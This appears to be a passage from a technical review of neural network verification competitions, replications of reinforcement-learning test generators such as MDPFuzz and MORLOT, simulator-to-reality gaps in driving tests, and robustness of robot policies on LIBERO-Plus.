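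| Dubins Rejoin | 656.5 s (78.7%) | 260.2 s (85.0%) | 66 s (90.1%) |

ε-ProVe was almost five times as fast as RF-ProVe on Lunar Lander, but RF-ProVe was almost four times as fast on Dubins Rejoin and also covered more of the region. Part of ε-ProVe's speed on Lunar Lander may come from its slightly less precise map.

Marzari and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it may come from how each tool covers the unsafe region. RF-ProVe took about as long on both tasks, while ε-ProVe took 21 times as long on Dubins Rejoin as on Lunar Lander, and PREMAP took eight times as long. ε-ProVe and PREMAP repeatedly split the input region, so they need many more pieces if the unsafe region on Dubins Rejoin has a complicated shape. RF-ProVe instead fits boxes to a fixed number of sampled inputs, so a complicated shape adds less to its running time.

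### Likely causes

The number of inputs is an obvious cause, since splitting input ranges soon becomes impractical as inputs are added. CORA's score falls from 98.4 on ACAS Xu to 2.9 on TinyImageNet. This comparison can't separate the effect of inputs from that of network size, because the TinyImageNet network also has about 3.6 million parameters, compared with 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network.

The tool nnenum scored 91.3 on MalBeWare but 15.0 on the CORA benchmark, although both include networks with thousands of inputs. On the CORA benchmark, it proved 19 properties, close to α,β-CROWN's 22, but found only four counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 131. Most MalBeWare properties are true, whereas most of the CORA properties that the tools settled are false, so a tool that is good at proofs but poor at finding counterexamples will do much better on MalBeWare.

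The number of parameters can also be a misleading guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, has 138 million parameters, yet nnenum solved 15 of its 18 instances, one more than PyRAT. Some of the properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few inputs to analyse.

Some tools can't analyse certain activation functions. Nnenum is designed for ReLU networks and has no results on a benchmark that also uses the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function. Only α,β-CROWN has results on a set of traffic-sign networks that reduce values to plus or minus one.

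The share of easy instances also affects the ranking. Six of the seven tools solved every instance in a benchmark of networks that predict how long aircraft parts will last, so all six gained the same 100 points. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that came ninth in 2026, helps to identify such benchmarks, because any benchmark it can solve is too easy to distinguish the leading tools.

Some benchmark designers remove easy instances. For CIFAR-100, the α,β-CROWN team left out images that basic linear bounds could verify. Relusplitter makes existing instances harder by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more ReLUs whose inputs can change sign. On the Relusplitter benchmark in 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the instances, PyRAT 35% and nnenum 11%.

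*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) studies causes of difficulty separately. It introduces VeriStress-GT, a program that constructs networks together with a proof that the property holds. One construction uses pairs of ReLUs with inputs such as t + 0.1 and 0.1 − t. The inputs add up to 0.2, so at least one is always 0.1 or more, and the two ReLUs can't both output zero. A verifier that bounds the ReLUs separately still allows both to be zero.

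Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers, including Marabou (a successor to Reluplex), on 225 such instances and two existing image benchmarks. The table gives the number of correct answers for some of the groups, with a dash where a tool didn't support the network.

| Group | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked ReLU pairs | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
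| Properties that only just hold | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Linear attention | 18 | 18 | – | 18 | – | – |
| Polynomial networks | 22 | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |
| MNIST (digits) | 90 | 41 | 38 | 35 | 47 | 37 |
| Oval21 (images) | 30 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 3 |

PyRAT solved the most instances on MNIST but came fourth on Oval21, where Marabou came first. All the tools ran without a graphics processor, which removed an advantage that α,β-CROWN has in the competition and may be one reason it didn't lead on either image benchmark.

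To find out why tools ran out of time, Troxell and colleagues measured five properties of each instance. One is how much precision interval bounds lose:

gap = (m − L) / |m|

Here m is the smallest safety margin found by sampling, and L is the lower limit that intervals give for the margin. In the earlier robot example, turning scored 3.5 and driving forward scored at most 2, so m is 1.5 if sampling finds the worst case. Intervals allowed a forward score as high as 4, so L is −0.5 and the gap is about 1.3. For the last 16 MNIST instances, the gap was at least 200,000.

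Another measure estimates how many inputs affect the margin. If gᵢ is the rate at which the margin changes with input i, the effective dimension is

(|g₁| + |g₂| + …)² / (g₁² + g₂² + …)

averaged over sampled points. It is 1 if only one input matters and 10 if ten inputs matter equally. It exceeded 1,000 for seven Oval21 instances that at most two of the verifiers could solve. The effective dimension can't exceed the number of inputs, so an eight-input policy such as Lunar Lander's can't be difficult in this way. Results on image benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to how a verifier will perform on small policies.

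### Whether the verdicts are right

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but most verifiers don't produce a proof that others can check when they report that a property holds. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of image transformers. The benchmark's designers had left out images with known counterexamples, and no other tool found a counterexample among the rest, so nothing contradicted Marabou's results. The organisers later found that these results were unsound.

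Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount this case in *SoundnessBench* and propose a remedy. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points but to resist attacks everywhere else. They searched for these planted counterexamples with strong attacks, one of which ran 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starts, and kept the 206 that the attacks missed. Each of these cases has a known counterexample, so any verifier that claims to prove there is none is wrong.

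The benchmark exposed errors in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On two networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported proofs of all ten false properties when they split on activations. Both tools use the auto_LiRPA library, which had an error in its handling of average pooling, an operation that replaces each small window of an image with its average. The library treated the distance from one window to the next as always equal to the window's width. Its developers have since fixed the error. Marabou gave 29 false proofs, on two transformers and a network with a different activation function, and the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, although neither could run the transformers.

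The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with 50 instances, all of them violated. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 but also reported 12 false proofs, and CORA reported 18 false proofs. Strict scoring counted all of these false proofs as correct, which gave NeuralSAT 84 points and CORA 36. Under tolerant scoring, both got 0. Kaulen and colleagues say that future competitions may score tools against the known answers instead.

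VeriStress-GT tests mainly for false reports of violations, because all 225 of its properties are true. Several verifiers made this error, often when the input region extended to 99.9% of the exact distance at which the network's answer changes. In a separate test with false properties, Troxell and colleagues found that one popular verifier mishandled output conditions joined by "or" and reported that it had proved false properties. Its developers have corrected this.

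Under the 2025 and 2026 VNN-COMP rules, if tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample. Its result stands only if the counterexample is valid, so one valid counterexample overrides the results of all the other tools. Troxell and colleagues also state that VNN-COMP uses majority voting when numerical tolerance issues make verifiers disagree, which these rules don't support. Majority voting would be risky anyway, since α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake through a shared library. Troxell and colleagues are right, however, that a false proof can earn points if no tool finds a valid counterexample.

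### Rounding errors

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the result. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. Different processors may add the numbers inside a network in different orders. If two actions have almost equal scores, the policy might turn when run on one machine and drive forward when run on another.

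Kaulen and colleagues introduced the tolerant version after finding counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The choice of version affected PyRAT's rank as well as NNV's. On MetaRoom, a benchmark about camera movements, PyRAT came first under the strict version and fifth under the tolerant one, because two of its 97 proofs then counted as wrong.

The strict version also accepted contradictory answers. On the 1,080 safeNLP instances, SobolBox earned points for 795 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 647 counterexamples, so both tools must have earned points for opposite verdicts on at least 362 instances. Under the tolerant version, 403 of SobolBox's answers counted as wrong, and its score on this benchmark fell from 64.4 to 0.

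The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted region, but allow the network's output to miss the unsafe set by up to 0.0001. A tool that reports such a near miss gets full points, and other tools lose none for claiming a proof, so opposite verdicts can both earn points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the organisers' own run of the network also involves rounding, while many verifiers' proofs assume exact numbers.

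Engineers can avoid most borderline cases by proving a slightly stronger property. They can require the score for turning to exceed the score for driving forward by more than any rounding error the network could accumulate, rather than by any amount at all. The proof then still holds when the policy runs on a different processor.

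## Why the ranking of test generators changes between benchmarks

Most rankings of test generators come from papers that introduce a new generator. The rankings in the MDPFuzz and MORLOT papers changed when other researchers repeated the experiments. In both cases, much of the reported advantage came from the experimental setup and little from the search method.

### MDPFuzz without its density measure

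MDPFuzz keeps a situation in its pool if it lowers the reward or if the run is unfamiliar according to the density measure. Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more failures with the second condition than without it. Mazouni and Gotlieb repeated the comparison, first with the original code and then with a program they wrote from scratch.

The original code differed from the published method in several ways. The pool filled up with final states in Coop Navi, a cooperative navigation task, whose code also had a bug in the sensitivity measure. It calculated a slightly altered situation but restarted the simulator from the unaltered one. Repairing only the pool would have made every sensitivity zero and crashed the program. In Bipedal Walker, about one alteration in five changed nothing. The code also capped each fraction in the density formula at 1. It updated its model of consecutive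 states with only a tenth of the states in a run, which Pang and colleagues said they did to save time.

The most important problem was that the code included the simpler version for only one of the four tasks, and that version still calculated every density and then ignored the result. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that Pang and colleagues ran it this way on the other tasks too. In a 12-hour test, that would have removed the simpler version's main advantage, speed.

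With the bugs repaired, MDPFuzz without its density calculation found more failures than the full version on three of the four tasks. On those three, it needed less than six hours to run as many tests as the full version ran in 12. On the fourth, CARLA, the full version found more failures in 24 hours. When Mazouni and Gotlieb left the Coop Navi bugs in place, the full version found more failures on that task, as in the original paper. This suggests that the bugs were already present when Pang and colleagues ran their experiments.

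These results don't show whether density is useless or merely slow. Mazouni and Gotlieb therefore used their own program to give each method 5,000 tests instead of a fixed number of hours. They also added Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, for a total of seven tasks. The simpler version found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on all of them, including 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA. Density therefore didn't help even when its computing time didn't reduce the number of tests MDPFuzz could run. It also more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA.

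The two CARLA results contradict each other, and Mazouni and Gotlieb didn't isolate the reason. The new program follows the published density formula without the cap, the budgets differ, and CARLA's traffic is partly random. Each result also comes from only three repetitions.

Poor settings could have caused density's results, so Mazouni and Gotlieb tried others. They varied the density threshold from 0.01 to 1 and tested 20 combinations of the two remaining parameters, the number of bell curves and how quickly the models adapt. No combination was clearly best. The threshold hardly mattered, because most densities were either close to zero or very large. For example, a run of 300 steps has a density of about 0.0001 if every fraction in the formula is 0.97, and about 7,000 if every fraction is 1.03. Changing the threshold from 0.01 to 1 doesn't change how either run is classified.

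### MORLOT and the collision sensors

MORLOT trains a second policy to change a car's surroundings while the car is driving. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* describes six requirements that MORLOT tries to make the car violate: staying in lane, not hitting the vehicle in front, not hitting a pedestrian, not hitting a fixed object, arriving on time, and obeying traffic rules. At each step, MORLOT chooses one of 17 small actions, such as increasing the front vehicle's throttle by 0.1, turning its steering slightly, or thickening the fog.

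It learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the total future reward for taking action a in state s. After each step, it updates the estimate using the reward r and the best estimate for the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over all actions a′. The learning rate α was 0.01 and the discount factor γ was 0.9. MORLOT has a separate table for each requirement. For most requirements, the reward is 1/d, where d is the distance from a violation, and it becomes one million when the violation happens. At each step, MORLOT uses the table for the unviolated requirement that gave the highest reward at the previous step, assuming that this requirement is closest to being violated.

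The original experiments tested TransFuser, a driving policy, on three routes in CARLA. In four hours, MORLOT found significantly more requirement violations than random testing or two existing search algorithms did. The difference was largest for collisions with the vehicle in front, which random testing never caused in ten repetitions on each route. MORLOT caused them in all ten repetitions on the straight road, ten on the left turn and two on the right turn.

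Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, traced this contrast to a setting in the code. By default, the program recorded a collision during random testing only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero. CARLA's collision sensors often register contact when this distance is still slightly above zero. MORLOT's code set the distance to zero whenever a sensor detected a collision, so collisions with a calculated distance above zero counted for MORLOT but not for random testing.

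Giamattei and colleagues ran MORLOT and both versions of random testing 20 times on each route. Each repetition lasted four hours, for a total of 720 hours. The table shows the average number of violations per repetition.

| Route | MORLOT | Random testing with sensors | Random testing with distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

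With the sensors on, random testing also caused collisions with the vehicle in front about as often as MORLOT did. Random testing averaged 1.50 collisions per repetition on the straight road and 9.20 on the left turn, compared with 1.40 and 9.60 for MORLOT. The two methods did not differ significantly on any route in how many of the six requirements were violated.

MORLOT had learned very little. Q-learning improves its estimates by returning to the same states. The original paper describes rounding the speeds and dividing the road into a grid, but Giamattei and colleagues found that the code identified each state by joining the unrounded values of 19 variables into one text label. The table of estimates kept growing at a nearly constant rate, which indicates that MORLOT rarely met the same state twice. Rounding alone might not have been enough, since even ten possible values for each of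 19 variables give 10¹⁹ states.

MORLOT also wasted time because of how it chose between tables. After it had violated the easy requirements, it usually targeted collisions with fixed objects, because their average reward was high. It spent the rest of the four hours on these collisions but never caused one.

### A redesigned tester that beat random testing

Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q and can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. They gave it a single aim, hitting the vehicle in front, and ran another 720 hours of tests.

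On the straight and right-turn routes, the DQN caused about twice as many collisions on average as random testing (p = 0.004 and p = 0.003). On the straight route, it also found its first collision about an hour earlier. Q-learning with the same single aim still did no better than random testing, so narrowing the aim was not enough without the neural network.

On the left turn, however, the DQN found significantly fewer collisions than random testing (p = 0.002). Most crashes on all three routes happened after the front vehicle hit an obstacle and stopped with its tail in the tested car's lane. The left turn has an obstacle straight ahead at the start of the curve. Only four of the 17 actions affect the front vehicle's path, and random steering to the left and right tends to cancel out, so random testing often sent the vehicle straight into the obstacle. The DQN earned a reward at every step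 for bringing the two vehicles closer, so it learned to steer the front vehicle back towards the tested car, which rarely caused a crash on this route.

On the other two routes, the same habit caused the front vehicle to crash into obstacles on the right. These two routes are also more alike than their names suggest, because the right-turn route begins with a long straight road and all its recorded crashes happened before the turn.

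Giamattei and colleagues suggest two possible improvements, which are to let each action take effect for several steps and to choose whole manoeuvres such as a lane change. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents two generators that do both. Each chooses among six manoeuvres for each of two nearby vehicles, and each choice lasts for 40 simulator steps. In a pilot study in CARLA, both generators significantly outperformed random testing. This supports the conclusion that reinforcement learning can help a tester, although the study is not a replication of MORLOT.

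### A larger comparison from 2026

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five test generators with random testing on BipedalWalker, CARLA and MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Each method ran for 12 hours on each task, with five repetitions. The table shows the average number of failures and, in brackets, the share of tests that failed.

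| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |

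QDFuzz is the quality diversity search from the study of fault diversity. G-Model creates situations with a diffusion model, CureFuzz favours runs that a neural network predicts poorly, and SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it resembles previous ones.

MDPFuzz found the most failures on all three of Kang and colleagues' tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict the replication, because they used an updated version that followed from it and don't specify whether that version still used density. Their result is evidence for MDPFuzz's basic loop of altering situations and keeping the promising ones. Mazouni and Gotlieb had also found that this loop beat random testing on six of their seven tasks.

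### Why correct experiments can still disagree

Researchers can correct faulty code and unequal measurement, but rankings would still change between benchmarks if they did.

One reason is that some studies limit the number of tests and others limit the time. Suppose that a share p₀ of random tests fail and each takes c₀ seconds, while a generator's tests fail at a rate p₁ and take c₁ seconds each, including its own calculations. The generator finds more failures than random testing in the same number of tests if p₁ > p₀. It finds more in the same time only if

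p₁/p₀ > c₁/c₀

On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz's tests failed 3.1 times as often as random ones but took 3.4 times as long, so QDFuzz found 9% fewer failures than random testing in 12 hours. The study of fault diversity limited the number of tests instead of the time, and MAP-Elites beat random testing on the same task. The difference in budgets can explain why random testing did better in only one of the studies.

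A time limit also makes the results depend on the computer and on details unrelated to the search. For ACAS Xu, Mazouni and Gotlieb took the function that generates random situations from the original code. Generating a situation with it was slower than altering an existing one, so a time limit would have penalised random testing for an inefficient function.

The time a generator spends on its own calculations matters less when the simulator is slow. Random testing took about 0.07 seconds per test on MountainCar and 18 seconds on CARLA. An extra 0.1 seconds of calculation per test would reduce the number of tests run in 12 hours by 59% on MountainCar but by only about 0.5% on CARLA. G-Model ran 39% as many tests as random testing on MountainCar and 23% as many on BipedalWalker, and it found far fewer failures on both. On CARLA, it ran as many tests as random testing and found 20% more failures.

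Some generators also run out of situations. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard situations from their pools so quickly that they stopped within four hours on MountainCar and eight on BipedalWalker. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures in every BipedalWalker repetition. Its pool started with 1,000 situations, so a larger pool might have given it a higher score.

How failures are spread over the possible situations also matters. MDPFuzz found only 2% more failures than random testing on MountainCar, where the tests varied only the car's starting position. Hundreds of thousands of random tests cover a single dimension so thoroughly that a guided search can find few additional failures. In CARLA, where the tests varied 63 numbers, MDPFuzz found 85% more failures than random testing.

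Failures can be hard to find even when there are few dimensions to search. Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped the failures in Lunar Lander by testing four million initial pushes, spaced evenly over the two dimensions. Only about 0.5% led to a failure, and these were concentrated in certain areas. Neither version of MDPFuzz beat random testing, although a search that moved towards those areas should have. At that failure rate, 5,000 random tests find about 25 failures, give or take five, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but not one as large as quality diversity search achieved in the same game with the same number of tests. The clusters therefore help a search that keeps a wide range of behaviours in its pool, but apparently not one that mainly follows falling rewards.

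The tested policy can also affect the ranking. Wu and colleagues compared a simpler generator, which adds up the rewards for violating two requirements, with one that learns to pursue both violations with varying weights. The simpler generator led on more measures for six of the ten pairs of requirements they tried, including all four that involved time to collision. The generators could hardly make the tested policy violate the time-to-collision requirement, so in those four pairs they effectively had only one requirement to work on, which suits the simpler generator. The ranking might have been different for a policy that violated this requirement more easily.

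### Weak baselines and different aims

A new generator can look good because its developers compared it with a weak one. Kang and colleagues note that studies often leave out random testing, as the original MDPFuzz study did. In their comparison, random testing found more failures than CureFuzz on all three tasks. A month later, *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) still described CureFuzz as state of the art, and some of this group had helped to develop it. A later generator that has only been shown to beat CureFuzz may therefore be worse than random testing.

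He and colleagues also use the test runs to train a second policy that may earn more reward than the tested one. Varied runs may be more useful for this purpose than a large number of failures.

The ranking can reverse when researchers measure the variety of failures rather than their number. Kang and colleagues grouped failures by how the policy behaved. On CARLA, MDPFuzz's failures fell into an average of two groups, random testing's into 6.2 and G-Model's into 10.4. Mazouni and Gotlieb had also noticed that random testing found more varied failures than MDPFuzz on CARLA. A developer who wants to know how many different things can go wrong might therefore prefer a generator that finds fewer but more varied failures.

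The ranking changes again when methods are judged by how much retraining on their failures improves the policy. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker policy on each method's failures, using the same amount of data each time, and then ran all six methods again. SeqDivFuzz had found by far the fewest failures, but only retraining on its failures reduced the number that every method found, by between 2% and 80%. After retraining on QDFuzz's failures, QDFuzz itself found 42% fewer, but MDPFuzz found 31% more. Testing with QDFuzz alone would have made the policy look much safer.

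### A procedure for a fair comparison

These problems suggest the following procedure:

1. **Use one test oracle.** Record every run and judge all of them with the same program, separate from the generators. Check beforehand that it recognises a few known crashes from each method. This would have exposed the problem with MORLOT's collision detection.
2. **Include simple competitors.** Run random testing over the same range of situations, along with a copy of the new generator that lacks its new feature. Remove the feature's calculations from this copy as well as its effect on the search.
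3. **Tune every method equally.** Wu and colleagues used the same automatic tool to choose the settings for both of their generators. It is best to do this on policies that are not part of the final comparison.
4. **Count all the simulation.** Include the runs that fill the pool, measure sensitivity or train the generator. Wu and colleagues' generators each had 1,200 training runs before the 100 runs that counted. Report failures both per test and per hour on the same computer.
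5. **Vary the tasks and policies.** Choose tasks with different numbers of inputs, simulator costs and failure rates, and measure the failure rates with random tests first. Use several policies for each task, since most generators tailor their tests to one policy and, as Betten and colleagues point out, it is unclear how relevant those tests are to others.
6. **Check and group the failures.** Kang and colleagues remove impossible tests by counting a failure only if a second, more reliable policy passes the same test. Report the number of different kinds of failure next to the total.
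7. **Repeat the experiment often enough.** If results vary between repetitions with a standard deviation s, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level takes about 16(s/d)² repetitions of each method.

The last step takes a long time for CARLA because results there vary widely. Kang and colleagues' results for MDPFuzz and QDFuzz had standard deviations of 55% and 68% of the average. If the standard deviation is 60% of the average, detecting a difference of half the average takes about 23 repetitions per method, or 276 hours. Five repetitions can reliably detect only a difference about as large as the average. MDPFuzz's lead over QDFuzz on CARLA, 291 failures to 195, is about one standard error, so their order on that task is uncertain.

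A shared program would make such comparisons easier. In the original MDPFuzz code, each task had its own copy of the generator, so a bug could affect one task and not the others. Mazouni and Gotlieb released their version as a separate package that works with any policy. They also propose a common framework with standard tasks and measures that every new study would include.

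## Why a pass in one environment may not hold in another

Whether a policy passes can depend on the benchmark, as can the ranking of the tools that test it. A new environment may contain more of the situations the policy handles badly, such as low sun for a car that relies on a camera. The policy can also pass one test and fail another in the same situation, because two simulators model it differently or because one simulator behaves differently from run to run.

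### The same scenario in two simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the same tests in two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. PeVi doesn't steer or brake, so it is not a full driving policy, but the experiment isolates the effect of the simulator well. The scene was a straight, empty road with one pedestrian crossing from the right. Five numbers described each test: the car's speed, and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two position coordinates.

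A genetic search produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, all of which ended in a collision or a near miss. A scenario counted as a violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. The totals were almost the same, but many violations disappeared when Borg and colleagues ran them in the other simulator:

| Simulator that produced the violations | Violations | Still a violation in the other simulator | Still dangerous, but PeVi detected the pedestrian | No longer dangerous |
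|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 0 | 24 |

Some passes in PreScan also became violations in Pro-SiVIC. PeVi detected the pedestrian in 171 of the PreScan scenarios but missed the pedestrian in 38 of these in Pro-SiVIC. No pass in Pro-SiVIC became a violation in PreScan.

Borg and colleagues point to differences in how the simulators model movement and sensors. In 106 scenarios, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, although they started from the same positions at the same speeds. The pedestrians also looked different, a running man in one simulator and a sprinting woman in the other. The experiment can't show which simulator was closer to reality, because it included no real car.

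The violations also appeared to have different causes in the two simulators. Borg and colleagues fitted decision trees to find what the violations had in common. The main factor was a car speed above 68 km/h in PreScan, but the direction and speed of the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC. The only pattern that held in both was that every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more led to a violation.

### Combining two simulators

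In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues use such disagreements to filter the results. They tested three lane-keeping networks (Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) in the simulators BeamNG and Udacity. They grouped the test roads by features such as the number of curves, calculated the failure rate for each group in each simulator, and multiplied the two rates. If a network fails on every road of one type in Udacity but on none in BeamNG, the combined value is 1 × 0 = 0.

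They then ran the same roads in a third simulator, a "digital twin" that closely models a real 1:16 scale car. The table shows how well each set of results correlated with failures in the twin. A value of 1 means a perfect linear match, and 0 means no linear relationship. In the last three rows, another network first made the simulated images look like photographs.

| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
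|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| Dave-2, photo-like | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur, photo-like | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch, photo-like | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The combination did better than either simulator in four of the six cases, but the improvement was clear only for Dave-2. In the last row, it did worse than both simulators. All the correlations for Dave-2 and Chauffeur were much lower with photo-like images, which are closer to what a real car's camera records.

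Multiplying the failure rates reduces false alarms, but it also discards any real failure that only one simulator reproduces. For a safety check, it may be better to count a pass only if the policy passes in both simulators, and to investigate every failure.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) also combines simulators, on the reasoning that a result is more reliable if two of them agree. *SimFusion* (2026) tests driving systems with simulators of different levels of detail.

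### From the simulator to a physical car

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares simulation with a physical Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale electric car with a camera. The car drove on an 11-metre indoor track, and the researchers built a copy of the room and track in a simulator. They used the same three network designs as Biagiola and colleagues. In normal conditions, every network completed 50 laps without leaving the track, both in the simulator and in the room.

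The researchers then degraded the camera images during the drive with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and low contrast, each at five strengths. This gave 285 pairs of runs. They scored each failure by whether the car got back on the track and how early it went off. The scores matched in 165 pairs (58%). The physical car did worse in 76 pairs (27%), and the simulated car did worse in 44 (15%).

Some of this gap may come from differences between the networks. The researchers trained two versions of each network design, one on simulated images for the simulator and one on real images for the physical car, so the two had different weights. The experiment therefore measures how well results transfer between similar policies. A single trained policy tested in both settings might behave more or less consistently.

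In normal driving, the networks' steering angles had a similar distribution in the simulator and on the physical car, but the cars' positions in the lane did not. The physical car turned more sharply and corrected its course more often. *Mind the Gap!* suggests that noisier images and the delay between a steering command and the car's response may explain this. A tester who compared only individual steering decisions would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

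Physical tests take time, so the researchers also looked for a way to choose which simulated passes to check. Of 86 tests that the networks passed in simulation, 25 failed on the physical car. During the simulated runs, the researchers measured the uncertainty of each network's steering predictions. Checking only the 42 passes with above-median uncertainty would have caught 21 of the 25 failures, whereas checking 42 at random would have caught about 12. However, 16 of the 25 failures came from Dave-2, so the method may not work as well for other networks.

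Tests with a model car on an indoor track leave out traffic, hills and high speeds. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reviews the wider research on the gap between test conditions and real driving, and the remaining challenges.

### The same simulator twice

A test is flaky if it can both pass and fail on unchanged software. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) examines flaky tests in two open-source driving simulators and five test set-ups. According to a summary by Biagiola and colleagues, flaky tests were common and could significantly affect the results of randomised test generators.

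Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on how failure was defined. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) examined tests in the CARLA simulator. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), that study found that one third of the driving scenarios were potentially flaky, for reasons that included bugs and the software that draws the images.

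Flaky tests make it harder to compare simulators. If a car fails a scenario in 30% of runs, two runs in the same simulator will give different verdicts 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, and so will single runs in two identical simulators. Testers therefore have to measure how often verdicts vary within each simulator before they attribute a different verdict to the choice of simulator. Borg and colleagues ran every Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result, because about a fifth of the simulator's messages were not reaching PeVi.

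Some testers discard flaky tests, as the 2022 study did. This removes noise, but it may also remove useful tests, since a policy near the limit of its abilities is likely to pass some runs and fail others.

### Robots that see the task from a new angle

Researchers often use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up a black bowl and placing it on a plate, to test large robot policies that follow written instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) repeats these tasks with seven kinds of change: camera position, the robot's starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background, image noise, and object layout.

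The table shows success rates in per cent. The results for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT come from *LIBERO-Plus*. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) introduces the MCF-Proto method. The last column comes from *ΔWAM* (2026), which doesn't give a separate figure for noise in its main discussion.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8 | 56.4 | 69.7 | 60.9 |
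| Robot's starting position | 3.5 | 31.9 | 66.0 | 96.2 |
| Wording | 23.0 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 91.2 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 | 98.3 | 86.8 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| Image noise | 15.2 | 75.8 | 84.0 | – |
| Object layout | 28.5 | 74.2 | 82.1 | 58.4 |

The developers trained their policies separately, so training may explain some of the differences between columns. Differences within a column are easier to interpret. For example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 93.3% of tests with a new background but only 31.9% with a new starting position.

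*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* offers an explanation based on how policies describe movements. Many use fixed coordinates, so the same intention, such as reaching for a handle, can require quite different numbers if the camera or the arm starts somewhere else. A new background, by contrast, doesn't change the correct movement. The paper's method, MCF-Proto, instead describes movements in a local frame that depends on what the robot observes.

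An overall score can hide these differences. It counts every test equally, so the kinds of change with the most tests have the most influence. ΔWAM's total is 87.8%, but the plain average of its seven success rates would be only 83.9% even if it had passed every noise test. For an engineer who plans to move the camera, the 60.9% success rate on camera tests is more relevant than the total.

The wording tests are fairly mild. *Libra-VLA* (2026) explains that they keep the meaning of the instruction and might replace "pick up" with "grasp". A policy that ignored the instruction and guessed the task from the objects on the table could still pass. To detect this, a tester would have to request a different task in the same scene.

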